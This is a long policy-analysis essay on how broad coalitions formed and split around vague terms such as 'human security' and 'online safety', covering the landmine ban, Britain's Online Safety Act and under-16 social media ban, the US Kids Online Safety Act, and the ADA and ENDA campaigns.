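Each reading suited the government that chose it. Canada had a long tradition of peacekeeping, and the wars of the 1990s were mostly civil wars. Japan could not easily offer soldiers but was one of the largest aid donors. Edström's *Japan and Human Security* (2011) traces the policy mainly to Keizo Obuchi, foreign minister and then prime minister, who took up the term as a financial crisis spread through Asia. In December 1998 Obuchi promised ¥500 million, then about $4.2 million, for a human security fund at the UN. By 2002 the fund had grown to about $170 million, according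 to Remacle's *Approaches to Human Security*.

| | Canada | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Civilians in violent conflict | Poverty, disease and economic crisis |
| Typical measures | Landmine ban, international criminal court | Help for the poor, health care, employment |
| Use of force | Possible in extreme cases, such as genocide | Not part of the policy |
| Main channel | Human Security Network | UN Trust Fund for Human Security |

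In practice the two readings overlapped. Axworthy at first defined human security to include protection from economic hardship, and Obuchi counted landmines among the threats it covered. Remacle found that Canada and Japan lobbied other governments together before the UN's Millennium Summit in 2000. This was possible partly because each paid for its own programme, so they never had to agree on whether to fund, for example, a court or a clinic. They also kept separate forums. Japan stayed outside the Network and in 2006 started the Friends of Human Security with Mexico. More than 140 countries have attended the Friends' meetings, according to Japan's UN mission.

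### Could anyone set priorities with it?

Paris (2001), in *Human Security*, called the term "human security" "so vague that it verges on meaninglessness". Paris also argued that this vagueness made it popular, because states, aid agencies and campaign groups with different goals could all support it. E-International Relations quotes Paris's description of the term as a "rallying cry" for a coalition whose achievements include the landmine convention. But its imprecision made it little help to policymakers who had to choose between goals. Paris suggested using it only as a label for a broad field of research.

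Suppose an aid minister has $10 million. The money could clear mines and save 40 lives, vaccinate children and save 400, or be lent to 20,000 farming families who would otherwise lose their land. Canada's reading favours clearing the mines, even though vaccination would save ten times as many people. Japan's reading covers all three projects but gives the minister no way to compare 400 lives with 20,000 farms.

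Defenders of the broad reading reply that the threats cause one another. *Human Security at the Crossroad* (Akiyama 2004) recounts that UNDP called the components of human security interdependent and argued that early prevention was easier than later intervention. A minister who looks at mines, disease and debt separately may miss that a debt crisis is about to start a war. That is a good reason to study the threats together, but the minister still has to choose which to fund.

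Defenders of the narrow reading accept much of Paris's criticism. *What is human security?* says the broad concept may be useful for advocacy but is of limited use for analysing policy, and notes that researchers have rarely worked with UNDP's version. Yet even the narrower agenda covered five themes and 22 issues by the middle of 2000, according to Small, who directed the Canadian foreign ministry's human security division from 1996 to 2000. Small attributes the agenda's successes partly to a determined minister who pushed it at every opportunity.

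Paris's objection also applies to older and more respectable terms such as "national security". Wolfers had pointed out that a government cannot work out from that term how much to spend on what. Defence ministries still set priorities, because they have the budgets, staff and procedures to do so. Human security had a small programme in one foreign ministry and a trust fund at the UN. Weak institutions may therefore have caused some of the problems that Paris blamed on the term's vagueness.

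Suhrke's history shows how a vague term and specific measures can work together. Canada used human security to bring humanitarian questions before the Security Council, and then asked for a debate and a report on protecting civilians in war. The UN Secretary-General delivered the report, which made 40 recommendations, in September 1999, and regular debates followed. The phrase "human security" appeared in neither the first debate nor the report.

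By contrast, Suhrke thinks the Commission on Human Security, which Japan initiated, was too broad for its 2003 report to have much effect. The evidence for this is thin. Suhrke found no reference to the report on the Norwegian foreign ministry's website between 2004 and 2012, but Norway favoured the narrow reading anyway. Remacle credits the commission with creating an advisory board for the UN trust fund. In the same article, Suhrke urges campaigners to focus human security on opposing American drone killings, and so had a stake in the question.

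### The landmine ban

Many of the same governments and campaign groups had already succeeded with a much more precise demand. In December 1997, 122 countries signed a convention in Ottawa that bans the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines. A surgeon could support the ban because of the injuries, an aid agency because mines kept farmers off their land, and a foreign minister because it would be a diplomatic success. They did not need to share a theory of security, which made the ban what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. Breaches, such as continuing to make mines, were also comparatively easy to identify.

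The landmine ban came before the Human Security Network. According to the Austrian Embassy in Washington's *Human Rights*, the Network grew out of cooperation between Austria, Norway and Canada on landmines. So a precise campaign helped create the vaguer coalition, and the shared word can only partly explain the ban.

A comparison with small arms suggests that precision was partly a result of easy agreement, not only a cause of it. In 1999 the Network's ministers wanted to "rid the world" of anti-personnel mines, but only to limit the "accumulation and uncontrolled spread" of small arms. Governments give rifles to their soldiers, and most give guns to their police, so a ban was out of the question, and the ministers would have had to argue about what "uncontrolled" meant. A simple demand was possible for anti-personnel mines because many armies could do without them.

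The choice of forum mattered too. Remacle writes that the organisers moved the negotiations out of the UN Conference on Disarmament, where the United States could block them, and drafted a treaty among willing governments. The United States, Russia and China did not sign, so the ban left out some of the world's most powerful armies. The International Criminal Court also went ahead without the United States, and its founding statute is a long text about crimes, procedures and jurisdiction. A coalition can therefore win something much more complicated than a one-line demand if it agrees on a definite measure and reluctant governments have no veto.

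Small adds that the risk of war between states was much lower in the 1990s. That risk has since grown, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the landmine convention because of the threat from Russia. Precision probably helped the campaigners win the ban and made it obvious when a government abandoned it, but could not keep governments in the treaty once they believed they needed the mines.

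### Canada drops the term

By the time the Conservatives came to power in Canada in 2006, human security had become closely associated with the Liberal Party. Small writes that the new government shelved the term and cut the funding. The change took time; Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada was still promoting human security on its website in February 2007. *Canada's new language for the world*, in Maclean's, later cited a report in the newspaper *Embassy* that officials were no longer supposed to use the phrase. One diplomat told *Embassy* that "anything that smacks of the previous government is totally verboten".

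Small notes that the government continued with some of the issues, and that its campaign against child and forced marriage could easily have counted as human security. Canada left because voters had replaced the party identified with the term, not because its allies had made it a better offer or quarrelled with it over the definition. Any coalition that depends on one government could lose it the same way.

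Suhrke searched official websites to see who still used the term. The Norwegian foreign ministry's site had only 37 references from 2004 to 2012, two of them about the protection of civilians. A search of the Canadian site in 2013 found 105, none later than 2004. A similar search for Japan had found 2,022 in English and 6,085 in Japanese. These counts are a rough guide at best. Canada had closed its human security website, so pages from after 2004 may have disappeared.

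Interest was also declining elsewhere. Martin (2010) argues in *The second generation of human security* that the UN's use of the concept "ran aground" because its meaning was unclear, it mixed up human rights with human development, and it covered too much. Martin saw more promise in the European Union, which was then developing its own version. By May 2025, the EU too appeared to be moving away from the concept (CIDOB, 2025).

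### The UN agrees on a meaning

In September 2012 the UN finally agreed on what human security meant. Some governments had worried that the term would be used to justify intervention, and Canada had given them reason to worry. During the 1999 Kosovo crisis Axworthy had argued that sovereignty "cannot be absolute" in cases of extreme abuse. Canada then sponsored the commission that proposed the "responsibility to protect", the principle that other countries may have to act when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities.

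The UN General Assembly's *Follow-up to paragraph 143 on human security of the 2005 World Summit* (2012) set out a compromise that recognises a right to freedom from both fear and want, which accommodated both Canada's and Japan's readings. But it separates human security from the responsibility to protect, rules out force and coercion, and imposes no new legal obligations. Other countries are to help governments "upon their request", and projects the trust fund pays for need the consent of the country concerned. UN News' *UN chief welcomes General Assembly's adoption of resolution on human security* (2012) reports that the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, called the resolution "an important milestone".

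This comes close to capture. Small describes the original agenda as a response to threats that people's own governments "would not or could not control". Under the 2012 text, a government that threatens its own people can refuse outside help. Still, weaker countries had good reason to fear that stronger ones would use humanitarian language to justify a war. Japan lost little, since its version had never involved force and its aid projects usually needed the host government's cooperation. The agreement mainly excluded the most ambitious part of Canada's version, six years after Canada's government had begun to drop the term.

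### Did "security" put soldiers in charge of aid?

UNDP had hoped that the word would move money from armies to development. In the 1990s, the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver pointed out the opposite danger. In his theory of securitization, someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, and argues that ordinary politics is too slow to deal with it. If the audience accepts this, the government can use exceptional means such as secrecy, emergency powers or force. Security ministries and the armed forces may then take over an issue that aid workers or local officials used to handle. A critic in Policy Options asked what would become of Canada's aid, environmental and health policy if all of them belonged to security policy.

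Akiyama shows that Obuchi changed how he translated "human security" into Japanese during 1998. In a speech in May, as foreign minister, he translated "security" as *anzen*, which is closer to "safety". By December, as prime minister, he was using *anzen-hosho*, a term otherwise reserved for defence and military matters. Akiyama thinks the new term made the problems sound larger, more urgent and more clearly the state's responsibility. It also helped Japan make up for its small military contribution abroad. The British government later made a similar change when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

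Japan's foreign policy as a whole became more military after the attacks of September 2001. Japan moved closer to the United States and sent non-combat troops to Iraq from 2004 to 2006. Remacle describes its human security policy as a "securitized" version of its earlier aid priorities. But the aid programme stayed civilian, whereas the simplest version of Wæver's claim implies that the armed forces should have gained control of it. UN agencies managed the trust fund, and Japanese diplomats, UN agencies and former members of the Commission on Human Security dominated its advisory board.

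Remacle does find that human security was flexible enough to fit almost any policy, including the American approach to terrorism, so Japan could send troops to Iraq without giving up its reputation for putting people first. Using the term did not shift aid to the army, but it gave critics little basis for objecting to the troops. However, Remacle does not compare individual aid projects before and after 2001, and some may have changed in ways that do not show in the fund's management.

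In Canada, aid and military work did come closer together. The foreign ministry set up a programme in 2005 to fund large political and security projects in countries affected by conflict, and in Afghanistan Canada tried to coordinate defence, diplomacy and development. Small regards this as a gain in coherence, while Wæver's theory gives reason to worry about who was in charge. But the Afghan mission continued for years after the Conservatives had dropped "human security", so the war and Canada's alliance with the United States explain the soldiers' role better than the phrase does.

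Armed forces have since started using the phrase. The illustrations in *Evolving Human Security*, a Canadian defence publication (Denov, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2023), include disaster workers providing drinking water in the Philippines and rescue swimmers on an operation in Canada.

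## What happened to the coalition behind "online safety"?

The UN could agree on a meaning for "human security" partly because its resolution imposed no new legal obligations. Campaigners for "online safety" wanted laws with large fines. Most of the coalition's quarrels began when legislators drafted those laws and had to specify which companies must act, which harms they must act against, and who would enforce the rules.

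| Group | What "online safety" mainly meant | What the group tended to want |
|---|---|---|
| Children's charities | Products that do not expose children to abuse or harmful recommendations | Duties on companies and a strong regulator |
| Bereaved parents | Preventing more deaths like those of their children | Accountable companies and, for some, a higher age limit |
| Women's groups | Freedom from threats, stalking and intimate images shared without consent | Rules that protect adults as well |
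| LGBTQ groups | Freedom from harassment, and access to supportive communities | Protection that does not hide information from teenagers |
| Religious conservatives | Keeping pornography and, for some, material on gender identity away from children | Age checks and parental control |
| Privacy advocates | Freedom from surveillance and data theft | Encryption and less data collection |
| Police | Finding and prosecuting abusers | Detection of abuse images, including in private messages |
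| Vendors of age checks | Reliable proof of who is a child | A legal requirement to check |

Privacy advocates opposed much of the resulting legislation, but they too claimed to be protecting people online. *Social media ban exposes children and adults to new harms* (2026), by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, warns that identity checks can lead to data theft, which helps criminals blackmail young people with sexual images. The vendors of these checks also had a commercial stake, since stricter rules bring them more customers.

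### Britain's Online Safety Act

In April 2019 the British government published a white paper on "online harms" that proposed a duty of care for companies whose users share content. Much of the public support came after the 2017 death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm. Her father, Ian Russell, became a leading campaigner. The draft bill that ministers published in 2021 had "safety" instead of "harms" in its title and replaced the single duty with many narrower ones.

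Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023. The Act requires companies to reduce the risk that users encounter illegal content and to protect children from some legal content, such as encouragement of suicide or eating disorders. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide turnover, whichever is larger, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Lords vote on under 16s social media ban*.

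The coalition's first serious split was over protections for adults. The bill ministers introduced in March 2022 would have made the largest platforms explain how they treated certain "legal but harmful" content seen by adults. A platform could have complied by announcing that it would leave such content up. But free-speech campaigners and some Conservative politicians argued that companies facing heavy fines would delete lawful posts to be safe. Kemi Badenoch, then a candidate for the Conservative leadership, called the measure "legislating for hurt feelings". Suicide-prevention charities replied that people do not stop being vulnerable when they turn 18.

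The allies had always had different harms in mind. Their differences became open opposition because the bill let ministers choose which categories of legal content it covered. In November 2022 the government replaced the duties on legal content for adults with requirements that large platforms enforce their own terms and give adults tools to filter what they saw. The protections for children survived. Women's groups had campaigned for a binding code on abuse of women and girls, but got guidance from Ofcom instead. Children's charities kept most of what they wanted while groups concerned with adults lost a lot, as if the charities had made a separate deal, though they had not asked for one.

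The dispute over private messages was harder to resolve by narrowing the bill. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the company carrying it cannot search it for abuse images. The bill let Ofcom order a service to use approved technology to find such images anyway. The service would probably have to check each picture on the user's phone before encrypting it, for instance by comparing its digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images.

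Police and children's charities saw scanning pictures on phones as a way to find victims, but privacy advocates saw it as a search of everyone's phone, which a later government could extend to other material. Mistakes were also a concern. A service that checked 100 million pictures a day and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 would flag 1,000 innocent pictures daily, and someone would have to look at them. WhatsApp and Signal said they would rather lose the British market than weaken their encryption.

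A specific enforcement power had turned the coalition's difference into open opposition. In September 2023 a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom would issue an order under this power only where technically feasible and where the technology met a standard of accuracy. Signal's president welcomed the statement, but the government said its policy had not changed and kept the power in the Act. Like the Brundtland commissioners' formula on nuclear power, the condition postponed the decision and let each side say the text supported its position.

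Some supporters of the Act came to think that companies had weakened it. In January 2026 Baroness Kidron, who founded the children's charity 5Rights, told the Lords that lobbying had diluted the system Parliament intended and that poor implementation had then undermined it (Parallel Parliament, *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill Debate*, 2026). This amounts to an accusation of capture. Kidron had helped to shape the law, so she knew it well but also had a reason to blame others for its disappointing results.

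### Should under-16s be on social media?

Frustration with the Act made a minimum age for social media attractive as a simpler measure. Australia had barred under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms in December 2025. The next month the British government announced a consultation on children's social media use, and Lord Nash, a Conservative peer, proposed an amendment to a bill already before Parliament. The amendment's text, published by UK Parliament, would have required all regulated services on which users share content to keep out under-16s within 12 months, using "highly effective" age checks.

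Parentkind's *Social Media Ban Joint Letter* (2026), which supported a ban, had 26 signatories from 13 organisations. But most of the established child-safety charities were opposed. The NSPCC, Britain's best-known children's charity, joined 5Rights, the Internet Watch Foundation, women's organisations and many others in signing Molly Rose Foundation's *Joint statement from children’s and online safety organisations, experts and bereaved families* (2026). They argued that children would move to other services and face the same dangers there. They also argued that children with little experience would suddenly be exposed to high-risk platforms at 16, and that LGBTQ and neurodiverse children would lose places where they found support. The signatories wanted companies to enforce the existing minimum age of 13 and, for older children, to block individual features according to their risk.

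Bereaved parents disagreed too. Ian Russell opposed the ban, and Mariano Janin, whose daughter Mia had died, signed the statement against it. Esther Ghey, whose daughter Brianna was murdered by two teenagers, signed a letter in favour. When the Lords backed the amendment, Ellen Roome, who believes her son Jools died attempting an online challenge, told reporters she was "really delighted" (Bernama). After the Commons rejected the ban, 21 bereaved parents called the vote "devastating" in an open letter (Newswav, *Peers vote again on under 16s social media ban*).

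An amendment caused this break by naming one age and one deadline and requiring a yes or no. Until then, everyone could call for tougher protection without saying whether a platform could be safe for a 14-year-old. Age checks were not the cause, since the charities that opposed the ban also wanted "highly effective" checks to enforce age limits. The ban's opponents also disagreed with one another. Baroness Fox opposed it as the product of a moral panic, according to Parallel Parliament, while Kidron wanted much stricter regulation of companies.

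The NSPCC's position was more conditional than the joint statement suggests. In *A social media ban would punish teenagers for tech platform's failures*, its chief executive, Sherwood, argued that a blanket ban "just doesn’t stack up as the answer". But in the NSPCC's *Government must stand up to big tech*, Sherwood also said a ban would be better than the status quo if the government did nothing else. Like group B in the example with ten measures, the charity might accept a ban if it doubted it would get the safer products it preferred.

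Some of the groups agreed on a shared demand. During the consultation, the NSPCC and the Molly Rose Foundation signed a letter with Smartphone Free Childhood, a parents' movement that had campaigned for a higher age limit. The letter asked the government to stop platforms from offering under-16s features such as infinite scrolling, disappearing messages and contact from strangers, according to Manx Radio's *Social media firms need to prove platforms are safe*. *A Joint Statement of Principles for Furthering the Protection of Children Online* (2026) similarly described safety as "the price for access to children". Supporters of the ban could read that as keeping children off a product until the company proved it safe, while opponents could read it as letting teenagers keep using safe products. Unlike the word "safety" alone, the letter named specific features, so a regulator could have acted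 on it.

MPs rejected a social media ban for under-16s for the third time on 22 April, by 260 votes to 161 (Alliance News, *UK MPs reject social media ban for under-16s for third time*, 2026). The government instead gave itself the power to set age limits by regulation. Less than two months later, Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced a ban. Constantin's *UK under-16 social media ban* (2026) had reported that Starmer was fighting to stay in office and wanted a clear win.

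When the government announced the ban, it cited more than 116,000 consultation responses and support from nine in ten of the parents who responded, who may have felt more strongly than other parents (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move*, 2026). Two-thirds of the young people who took part also agreed that under-16s should be kept off at least some platforms, so the charities could not assume that children were on their side. Amnesty International UK said the government had "the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription" (quoted in The Online Citizen, *Amnesty criticises UK under-16 social media ban, urges regulation of platforms instead*, 2026). The UK Safer Internet Centre (2026) objected to a ban "in isolation", which left room to support one alongside other measures.

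On 8 December 2026 the government, by then led by Andy Burnham, put regulations before Parliament. They will take effect on 26 May 2027 and should cover YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Discord and other large platforms, but not messaging apps (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Childhood first*, 2026). A service is covered if users can see one another's content and it has either an infinite feed or a combination of "persuasive" features and prominent ways to interact, such as visible likes on posts that others can reply to.

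Ministers also promise rules by May that would restrict livestreaming and contact with strangers for under-16s on any service that could not persuade the government it managed the risk. The charities had proposed something similar, so although they lost the argument over the ban, they may get part of their own programme alongside it. The coalition's members split over the ban but kept working together on other measures.

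Evidence from Australia is discouraging for the ban's supporters. *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills*, from The Nexus of Privacy, a blog strongly opposed to age checks, quotes a *British Medical Journal* study that found more than 85% of under-16s still using restricted platforms. A ban might still reduce the time they spend there, or work better for younger children who have never had an account. The British government's answer is stronger age checks, which intrude further on privacy.

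### The duty of care in the United States

In the United States, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in February 2022. Its central provision was a duty of care requiring platforms to prevent or reduce listed harms to minors, including eating disorders, substance abuse and suicidal behaviour. The bill also required stronger default settings for minors and tools for parents.

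Unlike a list of banned material, a duty of care can cover harm from legal material. Suppose a video app detects that a 14-year-old lingers on dieting videos and then recommends hundreds more. Even if each video is legal and harmless to most viewers, a regulator can ask whether the company should have foreseen the danger and changed its recommendation system. This flexibility appeals to child-safety groups because a company cannot escape the duty by inventing a feature that the law does not mention. But it also requires somebody to decide what counts as harm and what caused it.

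In November 2022 more than 90 organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and several LGBTQ groups, wrote to Senate leaders to oppose the bill. It gave enforcement powers to state attorneys general, most of whom are elected. Opponents feared that an attorney general could claim that information about being transgender made teenagers anxious or depressed, and that platforms would remove it to avoid a lawsuit. They also worried that parental tools could reveal a teenager's sexuality to hostile parents.

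The fear had some basis. In 2023 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supported KOSA, wrote that keeping "trans content" away from children protected them. LGBTQ groups and religious conservatives could both support safety for children, but once an attorney general could enforce the conservatives' definition of it, LGBTQ groups had strong reason to oppose the bill.

The sponsors redrafted the bill in February 2024. They left enforcement of the duty of care to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, and tied the duty more closely to design features such as automatic playback, notifications and personalised recommendations. GLAAD, the Human Rights Campaign, the Trevor Project and other large LGBTQ groups then told the sponsors in a letter that they would not oppose the new draft, though they did not endorse it. They thought the changes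 had considerably reduced the risk that officials would use the law against LGBTQ material.

The ACLU, EFF and the campaign group Fight for the Future stayed opposed because they objected to the definition of harm, whoever enforced it. A company cannot easily judge whether a recommendation causes depression without judging the content it recommends. They also said that a president could appoint FTC commissioners with the same views as a hostile attorney general. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the agency's two Democratic commissioners, which made FTC enforcement look like a weaker safeguard than it had a year earlier.

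After a redraft won over important critics, the Senate passed KOSA, together with a children's privacy bill, by 91 votes to 3 on 30 July 2024. Senators Ron Wyden, Rand Paul and Mike Lee voted against. Paul asked whether platforms would have to hide material about climate change because it makes young people anxious, so the worry about who defines harm extended beyond the left. House Republican leaders also had free-speech concerns and never brought the bill to a vote of the full chamber, so it did not become law.

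### Two bills with one name

In 2026 the House passed its own version of KOSA, without the duty of care, inside a larger package called the KIDS Act. According to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026), the Senate bill would require platforms to prevent harms that include eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety. The House bill would require "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against a shorter list: threats of violence, sexual exploitation and abuse, drugs, gambling and financial harm from deception.

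Both standards involve reasonableness, but a court would examine different things under each. MediaPost's *Senate Panel Advances Kids Safety Bills* (2026) describes the Senate duty as one of "reasonable care". In the example of the dieting videos, a court applying the Senate bill would examine whether the company took enough care when designing its recommendations. The House list doesn't include eating disorders. Even for a listed harm, such as drug sales, a court applying the House bill would examine whether the company had sensible policies and enforced them.

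House Republicans pushed the package through committee in March on a party-line vote. In May, dozens of state attorneys general from both parties opposed it because it lacked a duty of care and would override state laws, according to The Nexus of Privacy. Frank Pallone, the leading Democrat on the committee, then negotiated changes that added privacy protections and allowed states to pass stricter laws. The House approved the result on 29 June by 267 votes to 117, as Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports. That was 11 votes more than the two-thirds of those voting that the fast-track procedure required.

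Child-protection groups were now on both sides of the House package. Fifteen children's and medical groups supported it, especially praising its safety and data protections. But the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which clergy founded in the 1960s to fight pornography, hosted a briefing against it. Law professor Mary Graw Leary argued there that the bill would shield companies from the growing number of lawsuits over harm to children. Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, warned that companies could use it to get cases dismissed. Pallone replied that the bill was "a floor, not the ceiling" and that states could adopt their own duty of care.

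An old disagreement over how much a company owes its users turned into open conflict when the House offered a bill that could pass but lacked the clause some allies regarded as essential. Groups that accepted the bill could expect real gains in privacy and parental control, but those that refused feared that Congress would treat the problem as solved. Blumenthal also worried that lobbyists would exploit confusion between two bills with the same name. Voters and even senators might think that "the Kids Online Safety Act" had passed when the part its original supporters cared about most had not.

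Industry slightly preferred the House version. NetChoice, a trade group, called it an improvement on the Senate's "disastrous censorship regime" but still thought it unconstitutional. Yet several large companies had also endorsed the Senate's KOSA. Fight for the Future, quoted by The Nexus of Privacy, listed Microsoft, Apple, X, Snap and Pinterest. Meta joined them in June, after reports that the White House might combine KOSA with preemption of state AI laws. The campaigners took the endorsements as proof that the bill would not hold companies to account, but a company may endorse a bill that would do so because it hopes to gain on its rivals, as with sustainability standards, or wants something else in the same package. Still, the endorsements make it harder to present the Senate bill simply as the one that technology companies fear.

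On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA unanimously (Hagen (2026), *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Several senators dismissed the House package as "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). By mid-November, with the session nearly over, campaigners hoped to pass a different measure through the annual defence bill. It would make it easier for victims of child sexual exploitation to sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly helped their abusers (Mollenkamp (2026), *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). That harm is narrower and much less disputed than anxiety or compulsive use, so more of the old allies can support the measure without agreeing on what "safety" means.

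### Free speech and age checks

American courts have blocked many state laws that limit children's use of social media. According to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push faces First Amendment hurdles* (2026), laws in Arkansas, Georgia, Louisiana, Nebraska and Virginia failed partly because of how they defined a platform. Lawmakers usually exempt some services, such as news, shopping or sports sites, because otherwise the law would cover much of the internet. But officials may then have to look at what a site publishes to decide whether the law applies, and judges are especially suspicious of rules based on content. The Senate's KOSA has similar exemptions for news and sports.

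Supporters of the duty of care reply that it regulates products, not opinions. A notification sent at two in the morning can disrupt a child's sleep whatever it contains. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression rejects this distinction and argues that the government may pursue people who misuse a service but may not redesign the services everyone uses to speak. The supporters' argument is stronger for notifications than for recommendation systems, because choosing what to show someone is close to an editorial decision.

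House members presented their narrower bill partly as one that would survive in court. Representative Gus Bilirakis argued that "a law that gets struck down in court does not protect a child". The ACLU's Jenna Leventoff agreed that the House bill would probably lead platforms to remove much less information, but thought officials could still apply it much like a duty of care. Free-speech groups opposed the House bill because they thought it went too far, while defenders of the duty of care thought it didn't go far enough and opposed it too.

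Both versions of KOSA also divided allies over age checks. Supporters point out that the KOSA section of the House package expressly says that it does not require age verification. In a post republished among Techdirt's *Kosa stories*, Joe Mullin of EFF argues that the rest of the bill undermines this disclaimer. A platform would have to provide protections for anyone it "knows or should have known" was a minor, and a court would decide afterwards what it should have known. Even without a requirement to verify ages, the safest course for a platform would be to check everybody, through identity documents, facial scans or guesses based on their activity.

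Britain's regulations make the requirement explicit. When the government published them, the UK's data-protection regulator released reviews of 14 age-check providers and concluded that checks can respect people's privacy (Smalley (2026), in *UK unveils rules to ban children under 16 from social media*). This contradicts the claim that every method must expose personal data, but a platform may still choose a careless provider, and any provider could suffer a breach. Adults will bear some of that risk too, because a platform cannot exclude people under 16 without finding out which of its users are older.

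## Which broad coalitions held when they were offered part of what they wanted?

Child-protection groups split in 2026 over a House bill that gave them part of what they wanted. Three earlier American coalitions also received partial offers. Disability groups refused one in 1990 and still got their law. Most gay and transgender groups refused one in 2007 and lost the vote. Supporters of a nuclear freeze won a resolution in 1983 that left Congress free to fund new missiles.

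### The Americans with Disabilities Act

In the United States, blind people, deaf people, disabled veterans and parents of children with intellectual disabilities had their own organisations, many of which had competed for public money. Patrisha Wright was the disability coalition's chief negotiator on the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). She and West recall in *When to Hold ‘Em and When to Fold ‘Em* that blind people and veterans had lobbied most successfully. Social Security, for example, treated blind people more generously than people with other disabilities.

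Section 504 of the 1973 Rehabilitation Act helped to bring these groups together. It banned discrimination against "handicapped" people in any programme that received federal money. According to *Equality of Opportunity* (Young, 1997), congressional staff added the clause late and modelled its wording on earlier civil rights laws, and no member of Congress mentioned it in debate. But it gave people with very different conditions the same legal claim, and they soon had to fight for it together. Activists founded the first major organisation for people with all kinds of disabilities in 1974. In April 1977, after three administrations had delayed the rules needed to enforce Section 504, protesters occupied federal offices. More than 100 people stayed in the San Francisco building for over three weeks, until the government had signed the rules.

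A ban on discrimination is also easier for disability groups to share than a budget. Extra money for blind people's services may leave less for deaf people's, but a blind person loses nothing when a restaurant can no longer turn away someone with cerebral palsy. Even so, some disability groups were wary of a new civil rights law. In ADA Chronicles, Robert Burgdorf, who drafted the original ADA, recalled hearing that a task force of Washington disability groups wanted him to stop promoting his bill.

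By the time Congress was seriously considering the ADA, 80 to 100 people were meeting most Monday mornings to plan the campaign. Wright and West describe the rules the coalition had agreed at the outset. One was "one for all and all for one", meaning that nobody would trade away another group's protection. Another was to offer companies more time instead of giving up a requirement. Bus companies, for instance, had to fit lifts to every new bus but not to those they already owned. The coalition also negotiated through one person, so that Congress could not look for a more flexible disability group.

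In May 1990 the House voted 199 to 187 for an amendment by Jim Chapman, a Texas Democrat, that would have let employers move workers with contagious diseases, including AIDS, out of jobs handling food. Chapman and other supporters admitted they had no evidence of anyone catching AIDS through food handling, but argued that frightened customers would stay away. The bill already let employers remove anyone who posed a direct threat to other people's health, so, as a briefing in the Dole Archives pointed out, the amendment was aimed mainly at workers who posed no real threat. Five days later the House passed the whole bill 403 to 20.

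Every group except those representing people with HIV and other contagious diseases could have accepted the bill on these terms and lost almost nothing. Young reports that some advocates wanted to. Most refused because they did not think a law against prejudice should allow any exception for prejudice, and feared that people with mental illness would be excluded next. They also knew the people they would be abandoning. According to Corada's *Mobilizing the Disability Community*, the lobbying captains included staff from the AIDS Action Council and the Human Rights Campaign Fund, a gay and lesbian group.

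In late June, House and Senate negotiators removed the Chapman amendment, although the House side voted only 12 to 10 to do so. Both chambers still had to approve the new text. At a White House meeting around the Fourth of July, Wright and other advocates told President George H. W. Bush's counsel that they would withdraw their support if the amendment returned. Bob Williams, who had cerebral palsy, described how restaurants had turned him away as a child. The owners had said they knew he was harmless but he bothered other customers, the same argument made for the amendment.

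On 9 July the National Restaurant Association (1990) and other food industry groups asked Congress to restore the amendment. Senator Orrin Hatch, a Republican who had supported the amendment, proposed an alternative in which the health secretary would publish an annual list of diseases that people can transmit by handling food, and employers could reassign workers who had one of them. Senator Jesse Helms proposed a list of diseases that *may* be transmitted, which could have included HIV. The Senate rejected Helms's version by 61 votes to 39 and adopted Hatch's by 99 to 1. HIV has never appeared on the list, according to EBSCO's *Americans with Disabilities Act Becomes Law*.

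The law excludes some groups, although Wright and West write that the coalition "held tight in the end and no group was excluded from coverage". In September 1989 conservative senators demanded a long list of exceptions in return for their support. Chai Feldblum, a lawyer who negotiated for the coalition, told the journalist Sara Luterman that the first list had about 50 psychiatric conditions as well as homosexuality. The advocates negotiated it down to eight exceptions within minutes. Luterman reports in *Disability groups are standing united for trans rights* that these included "transsexualism" and most "gender identity disorders".

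*The ADA's Journey Through Congress* (Colker, 2004) contrasts how quickly Congress gave up protection for sexual minorities with its refusal to give up protection for people with HIV. A 1988 law on housing discrimination had set a precedent for both decisions. It covered people with HIV, but the Senate had voted 89 to 2 to exclude "transvestites" from its definition of disability. AIDS groups also had their own lobbyists in the coalition and several weeks to organise. Luterman's account mentions no transgender organisation in the 1989 talks. The pledge seems to have protected the groups that were there to invoke it.

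The coalition had made another large concession before the campaign began. The original draft banned discrimination in health insurance. Its first Senate sponsor, Lowell Weicker, represented Connecticut, where many insurers were based, and he would introduce the bill only without that provision. Many disabled people cared a great deal about insurance, but dropping the provision did not single out one disability, so it gave the coalition's members less reason to turn against one another.

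### The Employment Non-Discrimination Act

In 2007 gay and transgender groups faced a similar choice over the Employment Non-Discrimination Act (ENDA). For years its sponsors had proposed to ban job discrimination based on sexual orientation. One sponsor told the House that the 2007 bill was the first version to cover gender identity as well, according to the Congressional Record. In September, Democratic leaders decided they did not have the votes to pass this version and removed gender identity.

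This was an unusually clear case of a separate deal. Gay, lesbian and bisexual workers would get the protection their organisations had sought for decades, while transgender workers would get nothing. The benefit was real, since employers in 31 states could still legally fire people for being gay. *Legislative Bargain Frays Some in LGBT Community* (Women's eNews, 2007) reports that 195 of 519 large companies already had a perfect score for their policies on sexual orientation and gender identity, so a federal law would matter more to people who worked elsewhere.

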